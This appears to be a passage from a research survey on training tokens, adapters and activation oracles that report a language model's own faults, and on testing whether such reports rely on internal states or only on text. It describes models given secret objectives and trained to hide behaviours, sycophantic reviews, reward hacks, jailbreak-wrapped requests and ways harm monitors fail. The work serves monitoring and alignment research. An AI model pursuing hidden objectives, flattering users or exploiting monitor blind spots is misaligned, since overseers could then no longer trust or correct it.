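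Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the objection on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama decoder trained on LatentQA scored 0.64 on average, as did an ordinary Llama that saw the text but no activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn activations back into text and gave the recovered text to the ordinary Llama. It again averaged about 0.64, so rebuilding the input was enough to match the decoder on this benchmark. In further experiments, when a decoder's knowledge differed from that of the model under study, the decoder often answered from its own.

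In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact, and took activations from short neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". In one condition, they forced the model to use exactly the same phrases for the incomplete problem as for the complete one, so that only the activations at those phrases could differ. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. The oracle evidently didn't detect from these activations whether information was missing, though the experiment doesn't show that they contained the answer.

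The same study asked oracles whether a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer. With activations from the whole reply, the AUROC was 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because the probe was tested on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame such weak results largely on the threshold. On another sycophancy task, an oracle that kept answering "No" had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its Yes and No logits gave an AUROC of 0.83. Villuri and colleagues found the same fault in models that always answer YES. A poor threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.60, though, if that figure came from the underlying scores.

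Bauer and colleagues also built training questions that resist text inversion. They split a model's reasoning in two and had Claude write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. These questions helped more than any other single change in their new recipe. The full recipe raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Even with extra training on narrow tasks, the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes, so probes remain the standard to compare against for a fixed yes/no judgement with labels.

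Text inversion doesn't explain every success. *Taboo* models, which hide a secret word, can show this because several of them can process the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbaliser to three such models built on the same base, and it gave a different answer for each model when the text was the same. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model, and the description of the difference revealed the secret word for most of their models. In both cases the information must have come from the activations. However, Jakkli and colleagues point to evidence that this kind of fine-tuning adds a strong, constant signal to a model's activations, which may make artificial secrets unusually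 easy to read.

Results on more natural properties depend on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. Under nearly all of 32 phrasings, it did better with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either. The text therefore contained information that a stronger model could use, although Qwen3-8B's results may look like knowledge it has but can't state.

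Bazzani and Mossing also looked at invented facts, the topic on which the split-personality reviewer did badly. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result and didn't say so. Some descriptions of its activations referred to "mock license records" or to a fake audit, so the model seems to represent at least some of its inventions as inventions. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare methods. A model can also probably recognise a result it made up after a failed tool call more easily than a statistic it has partly memorised.

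## Choosing training examples so that the token reports rather than guesses

To train a readout token, developers need a label for every example, and the label should match the model's own judgement, which the token is meant to report. Developers can check whether an answer is right, but they can't look up whether the model recognised an invented figure as an invention, so they have to infer the label from outside the model. If they infer it from the text, the model can learn to make the same inference and match every label without using its own judgement.

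This is the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues, with the words of the conversation in place of the video.

### When guessing beats reporting

A model in training could settle on either of two strategies. It could *report*, which means giving the verdict that its own computation has reached, or *guess*, which means giving the verdict that a labeller would most likely reach from the text. Let r be the share of training examples whose label matches the model's own judgement, and g the share whose label matches the best guess from the text. Reporting matches more labels only if

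r > g

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 examples, the label can be guessed from the text in 900 and differs from the model's judgement in 120. A model that guesses from the text will match 900 labels, while one that reports its judgement will match only 880, so training favours guessing even though most of the labels are right. Developers can reverse this by correcting all but 30 of the wrong labels, which raises the score for reporting to 970, or by choosing examples that lower the score for guessing to 600. Comparing these scores is only a rough guide, because a real model can combine the two strategies and may find one much easier to learn than the other.

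### Paired instructions and five criteria

Dietz and colleagues attempted both when they built the training data for their switchable reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task with two system prompts, a neutral one and a biased one meant to provoke a particular fault. The model under study answered under each prompt. Claude then compared the answers, knowing which prompt had produced which, and wrote a review ending in PASS or FAIL. Finally, Claude removed examples that failed a set of quality criteria, leaving 28,321 examples from six models on 11 topics.

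The comparison gives the labeller information that a reader of one conversation lacks. If an assessment changes when only the system prompt changes, the prompt probably caused the change, even if the answer looks reasonable by itself.

An example of a fault has to meet five criteria:

- The model really commits the fault, in an answer it wrote itself. Other answers could teach the adapter to admit to things that the model never did.
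- The model is aware of the fault. If it isn't, there is no judgement to report.
- The labeller can reliably tell that the fault is there.
- The system prompt does not make the fault obvious.
- The answer doesn't make it obvious either, since an outside monitor could then catch it without the activations.

Authentic answers, awareness and reliable labels raise r, while inconspicuous prompts and answers lower g. These aims conflict because a fault that a labeller can detect with confidence is usually visible in the text. The paired answers are an attempt to avoid this conflict.

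The weak point is that Claude had to infer from the texts whether the model was aware of each fault, and nobody checked the activations. Developers could run a prompted probe on each answer and keep only the faults that it detects, but the training set would then contain only faults that a probe can already find.

Dietz and colleagues suggest further improvements that they have not tested. Developers could repeat the comparison until they are sure which factor changes the answer. They could hide the answer from the reviewer, so it must report what the model intended before it sees what the model wrote. They could also mix in answers by other models and train the reviewer to recognise them as foreign, a task whose labels are certain.

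### One essay, from prompt to label

In the sycophancy scenario, a user submits an essay for review. Suppose they ask for a mark out of ten and some comments. The neutral system prompt describes the model as a writing assistant. The biased one adds that the user is nervous about showing their work and that the model should be kind. Under the neutral prompt, the model gives the essay 5 and points out that the second half contradicts the thesis. Under the biased prompt, it gives 8, praises the writer's voice and suggests a stronger ending.

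The labeller sees both answers. Since the essay is the same, the kind prompt probably accounts for the three extra marks, and repeating each prompt a few times would show whether the difference could be chance. The model can evidently find the contradiction, though this doesn't prove that it noticed it while writing the kind answer. The labeller writes a review in the first person, such as "I saw that the second half contradicts the thesis and left this out to spare the user's feelings", and ends it with the flag FAIL. The training input is the kind prompt, the essay, the answer that gave the essay an 8, the trigger token and an instruction to check for sycophancy. The target is the review, including its flag.

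Small changes would make the example useless. If the system prompt forbade any mention of flaws, or the answer called a muddled essay a masterpiece, the label could be guessed from the text. If the neutral answer had also omitted the contradiction, the model probably hadn't detected it, and the example would teach the adapter to describe an oversight as flattery.

A set of such examples can still fail as a whole. If kind prompts always led to FAIL and neutral prompts to PASS, the adapter could read the label off the system prompt and ignore everything else. The set therefore needs cases where the kind prompt changed nothing:

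| System prompt | Mark given | Mark under the neutral prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 8 | 5 | FAIL |
| Kind | 8 | 8 | PASS |
| Neutral | 8 | 8 | PASS |
| Neutral | 5 | 5 | PASS |

The two kind cases have the same prompt and the same mark but different labels. To separate them, the adapter needs information about the mark the model would have given without the pressure. A capable outsider could still guess the label by marking the essay, so the most useful essays are those on which this model's honest mark differs from everyone else's.

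*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) builds that idea into the label. The study fine-tunes four models to predict their own measured behaviour, such as how many of 100 similar questions they would answer with Yes. These rates are much alike from model to model, so a model could score well by describing a typical model. Another version of the label is therefore the difference

d = own rate − average rate of other models

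If a model answers Yes 70 times and the other models average 65, the target is +5. These differences barely correlate across models, so knowing how models generally behave is little help in predicting them.

### Why the target faults stayed out of training

Dietz and colleagues had to take more care with the training set written by the test model that has 52 invented preferences to hide. They removed the topics of reward hacks, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) and sycophancy. If they had kept these topics and mentioned the reward hacks in the labels, the training examples would have resembled the test and inflated its result. Leaving the hacks out of the labels would have taught the adapter that an answer with a reward hack deserves no comment.

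The second risk exists in any training set. Labellers mark the faults they recognise, and each fault they miss becomes an example of not reporting it. Naming a fault in the instruction reduces this risk, but doesn't help when the labeller misses the named fault.

### Mistakes that the model makes and then admits

Developers don't need a labeller if they create the fault themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote a right and a wrong answer to each of 385 school-level questions, which gave 770 examples. In each example, the model answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model honestly says yes or no. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the model's replies, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it answered wrongly 39% of the time and correctly stated whether an answer was true 96% of the time.

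The researchers then gave the model a secret objective, such as sharing a person's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. After tasks of 20 to 150 turns, they asked whether it had hidden goals. They scored the replies by F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 and the trained model scored 0.98. The trained model scored only 0.32 when asked instead whether it was engaging in behaviour that could cause harm.

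These labels don't force the model to consult its internal state. Anyone who knows the school facts can tell a true answer from a false one, so g is close to 1. The secret objective was also in the system prompt, where the model could read it. When the trained model answered questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it still scored 0.90. Mainly, a willingness to admit things carried over. That is useful if a model withholds a verdict it could easily give, but it isn't evidence that the model can state a verdict that only its activations contain. The confessions also required the model to break a confidentiality order, and training had made it less obedient in general. When a system prompt and a user conflicted, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

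Most of the transfer disappeared when the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained only the admissions. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model no longer revealed what its objective was on any task. Telling the model in the system prompt to answer falsely, which made the errors more its own, restored part of the effect.

In another variant, Li and colleagues tested the model's belief against the truth, using hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, with the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. One version of the data correctly labelled this answer as false, and the other labelled it as true, as the model appeared to believe. The transfer mostly disappeared when the labels followed the truth, and most of it returned when they followed the model's apparent belief. This is the most direct evidence here that a label should match the model's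 judgement even when the judgement is wrong.

### Hundreds of models with known habits

Labels can also be true by construction. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of one base model, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. The collection covers 682 behaviours in eight categories. One shared adapter A then learns to make every copy describe its own behaviour. For copy i, with its behaviour weights Δᵢ and the base model M, the loss is

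−log P(description of behaviour i | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

The same question can have hundreds of different right answers, depending on which copy receives it, so g is very low. The questions varied with the type of behaviour, so their wording could reveal the category but not the specific behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. To stop the adapter from relying on incidental traces of the fine-tuning, the researchers removed explicit mentions of the behaviours from some of the training data and mixed ordinary conversations into other parts.

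The researchers kept a tenth of the copies out of this training. They then applied the trained adapter to those copies and had another model grade the resulting descriptions from 1 to 10. To suppress plausible but false reports, they trained the adapter further to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower.

On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour, an investigating agent found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter led the test model with the invented preferences to report 16 of the 52, compared with two without the adapter. It never led the model to report the underlying aim of pleasing the reward model.

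Much of the information seems easy to elicit. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, adding one fixed vector at a single layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.4 times the original model's. The adapter's main fault is that it tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that have none of them. Behaviours added by fine-tuning may also be easier to report than those a model has always had. The rate of correct reports was 8–10% when the researchers built a hidden behaviour into the base model before training the adapter, and 22–26% when they added the behaviour afterwards.

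The labels describe general habits, whereas a readout token has to judge particular answers. A variant of the training comes closer to that format by including yes/no questions about whether the model has a specific behaviour. The adapter answered over 90% of these correctly.

Developers can also use a physical property of the running model as the label. In *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026), two modified models learned to name the number format they were running in, and were correct in 99.9% and 98.9% of multiple-choice trials on new questions. The unmodified model scored 11.5%, which is chance level. No question contains the answer, so the reports must depend on the model's state. But the unmodified model's states barely distinguished some of these formats, so the training added a largely missing ability to detect the format rather than teaching the model to report a judgement it already held.

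### Rewarded confessions and labels from a later state

OpenAI's confessions method (2025) uses a reward instead of a fixed target. As Dietz and colleagues describe it, the model writes a confession after its main answer and is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well it did the task, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce its reward. In the earlier proposal for a misalignment token, by contrast, a bad reply with the token received a lower reward than a good reply. Dietz and colleagues report that the confessions method missed few cases of misbehaviour.

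Separating the rewards removes a reason to hide faults, but a grader still has to decide whether a confession is honest, so the confession reward r depends on what the grader can find out. A grader that judges by the transcript will reward "nothing to confess" whenever it misses a fault.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* takes its labels from the model's own activations. A linear probe reads the hidden states after the answer and learns from true labels how likely the answer is to be right. A second predictor reads the states from before the answer and learns to match the probe's output t by minimising

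Σ (prediction − t)²

On average over five models, this predictor ranked right and wrong answers better than a probe trained directly on true labels at the same early point:

| AUROC | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, true labels | 0.696 | 0.628 | 0.634 |
| Before the answer, labels from the later probe | 0.731 | 0.696 | 0.652 |
| After the answer, true labels | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.668 |

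A plausible reason is that t contains less noise. A true label marks a lucky guess as fully correct, whereas the later probe may give it 0.6. The study used t to train a regression, but developers could also use it as the target probability for a token. However, the later probe learned from correctness labels, so its output reflects any shortcuts those labels allowed.

| Source of labels | What settles the label | What the text can give away | What the report is about |
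|---|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions | A labeller who compares two answers | Much of it, through the prompt and the quality of the answer | A fault in one answer |
| Admitted mistakes | The developers' choice of a true or false answer | All of it, to a reader who knows the facts | The truth of one answer |
| Known behaviours | The developers' fine-tuning | The category at most | A general habit |
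| Rewarded confessions | A grader | Whatever the grader relies on | A fault in one answer |
| Later confidence | A probe on the states after the answer | The difficulty of the question | The chance of being right |

### What ten models learned from accuracy labels

Good labels still don't determine what a model learns, because several internal signals may fit them. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. They trained an adapter together with a linear output on the last hidden state, which works much like a pair of new tokens. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test always used categories absent from training. On these,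 the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 before training, when the models stated their confidence in words.

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, *output consistency*. For a question with M options, it is

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if its favourite is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

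On medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The difference seems to depend on how similar the test was to the training data. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set contained multiplication by longer numbers and other one-digit problems. The medical test used fields separate from those in training, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or academic questions, their predictions also followed consistency.

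The models learned to track consistency early in training. On the academic and medical sets, they later learned the accuracy of individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test. When the researchers moved the output to the middle of the network, predictions still tracked consistency but tracked accuracy much less.

Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as a first-person ability, because it relies on the model detecting how settled its own answer is. They compare accuracy tracking to the predictions of an observer who has watched the model and learned which topics it is good at. On this reading, the predictions that fitted the labels best were the least introspective. A high score on examples similar to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a token reports an internal state.

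A token trained on correctness may therefore miss confident errors in new subjects. If the model holds a false belief as firmly as a true one, there may be no latent judgement of error to report. Developers who want a report of the model's own view can label the questions it gets confidently wrong by what it believes, as Li and colleagues did. Developers who want to detect errors need labels based on the correct answers, but these will probably help mainly on familiar subjects. On unfamiliar subjects, they should compare the token with output consistency, which they can compute from the answer probabilities without training.

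### Topics, balance and numbers

Varying the training examples has the clearest experimental support. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 correctly described 20.5% of held-out behaviours when trained on one category of behaviour and 64.4% when trained on seven. On AuditBench, the success rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. Adding more examples of the same kind helped much less. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, training on 40% of the behaviours in each category was enough to get the full AuditBench result. Developers should therefore use a limited budget to add new kinds of fault. Variety doesn't guarantee transfer to every fault, since the split-personality reviewer failed on invented statistics.

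The test set should include whole topics that are absent from training, some of them far from any training topic. Work by Yax and colleagues directly supports this, since their arithmetic test gave much better results than their medical one even though its category was also kept out of training. Nobody has established how far from the training topics a test topic needs to be.

Advice on balancing the examples rests mostly on argument. PASS and FAIL should be equally common within each topic and under each kind of system prompt, or the topic or the prompt alone will predict the label. The text as a whole shouldn't predict the label either, so a text-only classifier should be right on about half of the examples. If every example it gets right were deleted, it would be wrong on all the rest, and because there are only two labels, a model could match them all by reversing the classifier's guess.

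The little evidence on how to balance training examples concerns harmless ones. When Shenoy and colleagues included a category of 100 harmless role-play models in training, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that a category with no harmful models teaches the adapter not to expect harm. Mixing harmful and harmless cases within each category might avoid this. The figures count only correct reports, so they don't show whether false reports also fell, which could justify including the harmless models.

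Li and colleagues' experiments support using the model's own mistakes and using labels that match its beliefs, at least for teaching it to admit things. The inequality implies that the model must be aware of the fault and that the text must not reveal it, but Dietz and colleagues did not train a reviewer without these requirements to measure the difference.

A few hundred examples can be enough. Li and colleagues used 770, and the distilled confidence predictors improved little beyond 300 to 400. The second figure understates the data needed, because the probe that supplied the predictors' labels had learned from the full training set. When Yax and colleagues trained for longer on the same examples, their models mainly learned how they had done on those particular questions. Accurate labels seem to matter more than a pure or large training set. Li and colleagues' model revealed more about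 its hidden objectives when they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data, but transfer weakened when they reversed 10% of the admissions, about 77 examples.

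## Testing whether the verdict could have come from the text alone

A model's sampling temperature controls how random its choice of words is. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues tested the apparent ability of some models to tell, after writing a sentence, whether their temperature was high or low. They asked for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence at a range of temperatures. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

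A readout token can succeed by predicting a labeller's verdict from the words alone, so high accuracy shows that the verdicts are mostly right, but not that they depend on the model's internal state. That dependence would require what philosophers call *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines this strictly. A model has privileged access to information if it can reliably recover that information because its internal states encode it, while an outsider who knows only the model's input and output can't.

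### Four comparisons on identical examples

Developers can measure how much of a token's performance a method that uses only the text could match. They have to test every method on the same examples and give every trained method the same training examples and labels.

| Compared with the token | What it has to go on | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count or sentence-embedding classifier | The text | Fairly simple features of the text are enough |
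| A different model trained on the same data | The text and its own understanding of it | The reporting model's own states add nothing |
| An untrained copy reading the same answer | The text and what it already knew | Training the token added nothing |
| The model's ordinary behaviour, at the same false-alarm rate | Whatever the model acts on | The token adds nothing to what the behaviour shows |

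A word-count classifier usually gives rare words more weight than common ones and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. A sentence-embedding classifier fits the regression to a vector from a general-purpose text encoder instead. Both take little compute, and a probe may not beat them, since a classifier with ten surface features beat Villuri and colleagues' probe on answers the models had written themselves.

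Comparing the token with a different model is more demanding, because that model also understands the text. It works best in both directions. Suppose models Q and L each learn to predict Q's behaviour and L's behaviour, and let a(Q, L) be Q's accuracy in predicting L. The advantage of predicting oneself is

½ [a(Q, Q) + a(L, L) − a(Q, L) − a(L, Q)]

If Q is the better predictor, a(Q, Q) and a(Q, L) rise equally and the effect cancels out. It also cancels out if Q's behaviour is easier to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in this way to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model judged claims about the other's behaviour as well as the other model did, so there was no sign of privileged access.

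Other experiments did find an advantage. In one by Binder and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable, so developers have to test for it when they train a new token.

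The untrained copy is the weakest of these comparisons to run alone. Ordinary Llama caught 46.1% of the test model's bad answers before training, but about as many as the insider afterwards. Comparing the insider only with the untrained copy would therefore have made its privileged access look far greater than it was.

Testing both on the same examples also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 shared examples, only the token is right on 60 and only the baseline is right on 40. The token leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point, because only the 100 disagreements contribute to it. With separate test sets and accuracies near 90%, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

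### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an experiment must meet two conditions to show that a model introspects, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that cues in the input not be enough to solve the task. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

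Privileged access doesn't guarantee second-order computation, because every task a model performs runs on hidden states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review reads its own hidden states, but this isn't called introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually large. The rule might detect tampering reliably without representing anything as tampering, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from real self-monitoring.

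They then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learns to predict labels that come from its own hidden states. The researchers show it sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and fit a probe that separates ethical from unethical actions. They sort the sentences into two groups by the probe's output, put examples with their group labels in the prompt, and ask the model to label new sentences. The model does well, which looks like evidence that it can monitor the probe's direction in its activations.

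But the labels largely follow the ethics of the sentences, which a reader can judge from the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe. The probe then defined an arbitrary direction that the model could still have monitored in principle, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

A hidden state has thousands of entries, so an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples, even with perfect access to the state. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, gave it enough examples to determine the direction, and got the same result.

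In another version, the labels come from the direction along which the hidden states vary most, without any reference to ethics. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained probes on the average of the tokens' input embeddings, which contain nothing the model has computed about the sentence. The probes still matched or beat the model's own predictions.

They found the same weakness in a related experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. In that experiment, a prompt might assert that the capital of France is Rome, and the labels record on a three-level scale how strongly "Paris" or "Rome" figures in the model's hidden states. Probes given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" reached accuracies of 0.50 to 0.57, while the models themselves reached 0.42 to 0.54. The comparison is uneven because the probes had 450 training examples and the models had only 30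 in the prompt, but it does show that much of the label can be predicted from the two names alone.

In the second kind of experiment, Anthropic's injected-concept test, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The text stays the same, so it can't reveal whether a concept was injected. But the original design has only normal trials and injected trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials.

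Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called *gaslighting*. They left the activations unchanged and wrote an obsession into the prompt, for example "You are obsessed with apples" followed by many similar lines. A model that specifically detects injections should not report one in these trials. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters reported an injection in 10.9% of the injected trials and 48.5% of the gaslighting trials.

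They also gave models a third answer, "prompt manipulation". With one wording of the instructions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama labelled 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulations. None of the models that had passed the two-way test reliably told the two interventions apart. A general sensitivity to irregularities would explain this, and it may need only a simple mechanism. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a linear probe can partly locate such a disturbance even in a network with random, untrained weights.

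Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection. They say that models could probably learn to tell the two interventions apart, and that passing even the three-way test would not establish second-order computation.

### Weaker forms of privileged access

One reply is that these conditions are too strict. Singh and colleagues themselves note that some philosophers think people infer self-knowledge indirectly, the same way they infer knowledge of other people. Singh and colleagues criticize claims of a dedicated capacity to inspect hidden states.

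Privileged access can also be a matter of degree. Song and colleagues require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Belinda Li's weaker definition, in *Introspective Interpretability*, says a model has privileged access if it explains itself more accurately than a second model with the same resources for training and use, and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The second model might eventually match the first, but only with more data or computation. Li expects the advantage to be largest when training examples are scarce.

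Binder and colleagues' result could meet this weaker standard without any self-monitoring. They point out that the model might simulate the answer it would give and then identify the property it was asked about. An outsider can't run that simulation from the prompt alone, but the simulation doesn't represent the model's own states.

A readout token doesn't need second-order computation. If a simple detector responds only to the internal state that marks a reward hack, its verdict is as faithful as developers need. Privileged access matters, at least in Li's sense, because without it a separate model reading the text would work just as well. The gaslighting result matters too, because a token that responds to anything unusual will flag odd requests as readily as misconduct.

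Holding the visible text fixed is the cleanest way to remove textual cues. Aoki and colleagues did this to test a related claim, that models can control their activations as well as report them. A model repeated one sentence 50 times while trying to raise the score a hidden probe gave its activations, for instance for positive sentiment. If the model had this control, rewarding opposite directions should have produced different activations and different answers when the model was asked whether the sentence was positive or negative. Across both measures, the expected difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons. The results varied between models, and the effects were always small. A model that fails this task may still be able to report a state, because reporting a state is easier than changing it.

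### Harm monitors and the model's own refusals

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran most of these comparisons at a larger scale in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 38 "readers", or methods for detecting harmful requests from activations, on 15 open models. The readers include linear probes, small neural networks and Latent Guard, a published monitor that checks whether hidden states lie closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. Each reader uses the activations at either the last token of the request or the last token before the reply begins.

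On test requests that resembled the training examples, every method was almost perfect, even the one based on word counts. Mishra and colleagues therefore tested the methods on 2,248 reworded requests whose wording suggested the wrong verdict. Harmful requests were written in slang, given a respectable-sounding justification or placed inside a jailbreak. Some harmless ones used alarming words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay.

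The model's ordinary behaviour here is whether it refuses a request. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare a reader with a model's refusals, the researchers set the reader's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, then counted the harmful requests it flagged.

| Method | Reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
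|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, linear | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embedding, small network | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | End of the request | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | End of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small network | End of the request | 0.81 | 36.0% |
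| Latent Guard, original version | Just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |

All figures are medians over the models. The classifiers and readers were trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, except Llama Guard, which was already trained, and the original Latent Guard, which had 100. Probes on activations at the end of the request did about as well as sentence embeddings trained on the same examples. Llama Guard did better than the refusal, but the only activation reader in the table that clearly did so was the one applied just before the reply.

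That reader turned out to copy the refusal. To show this, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests on which two models, A and B, disagreed, so that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's reader picks out the requests that A refused, and π(B) the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both readers depend only on the text, and in the same way, they rank the requests identically. If that ranking fits A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it fits B's with 0.3, and Π is 0. On natural requests, Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that the model's reply opens with a refusal, a direct measure of the decision, scored 0.45.

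On the reworded requests, every reader with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusal by 4 to 10 points, and no reader with a Π of 0.18 or less beat it by more than 3. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. Training on more harm labels moved the probes that read before the reply away from the refusal decision and made them worse. The linear probe beat the refusal by 8.2 points when trained on 100 examples of each kind, but trailed it by 2.5 points when trained on 2,000.

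A copy of the refusal can flag more cases than the refusal itself because the copy is graded and so also picks up near-refusals. The researchers had also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed some. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that this search counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. But a few of the flagged replies the researchers read did comply fully, so the reader isn't only correcting the phrase search.

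The text baselines did worse than the activation probes in some cases. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear sentence-embedding classifier's, and the probe was clearly ahead in all 15 models. Probes could also avoid flagging requests that were alarming but harmless. But with its threshold set for those requests, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers.

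Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on its text, so text classifiers have an advantage here. The result could differ for a question about the model's own conduct. The study also tested only simple readers at two positions, so it could have missed a judgement spread over several positions.

The two baselines test for different failures. A token that only judges the text will have a Π near 0, and one that copies the model's behaviour will share its blind spots. To be useful as an independent check, a token has to carry information that is specific to its model and that the model's behaviour doesn't already show. None of the 38 readers clearly met both conditions. A harm token at the start of a reply is especially prone to copying, because the model is deciding at that point whether to refuse.

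### Swapping the prompts behind the answers

Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much their split-personality adapter relies on the model's own reasoning. They swapped the neutral and biased system prompts in their data but kept the answers, so that a flattering review of an essay follows the neutral prompt and a frank one follows the prompt that asked for kindness. An adapter that guesses from the prompt should do worse on the swapped data.

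The test used two adapters for Gemma-3-12B. One was trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, and the other on answers by Qwen3-14B. Gemma didn't write Qwen's answers, so it has no earlier reasoning about them to draw on.

| Whose answers the Gemma adapter reviews | Accuracy lost when the prompts are swapped |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 9.2 points |
| Qwen's | 4.5 points |

With Qwen's answers, the loss can come only from clues in the text and from reasons that Gemma reads into it afterwards. With Gemma's own answers, the swap also breaks the link between the answer and the reasoning that led to it. If s is the loss from textual clues and r the loss from the model's own reasoning, then

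s + r = 9.2 and s = 4.5, so r = 4.7

Dietz and colleagues conclude that the adapter relies on both to a roughly equal extent, and call the split approximate.

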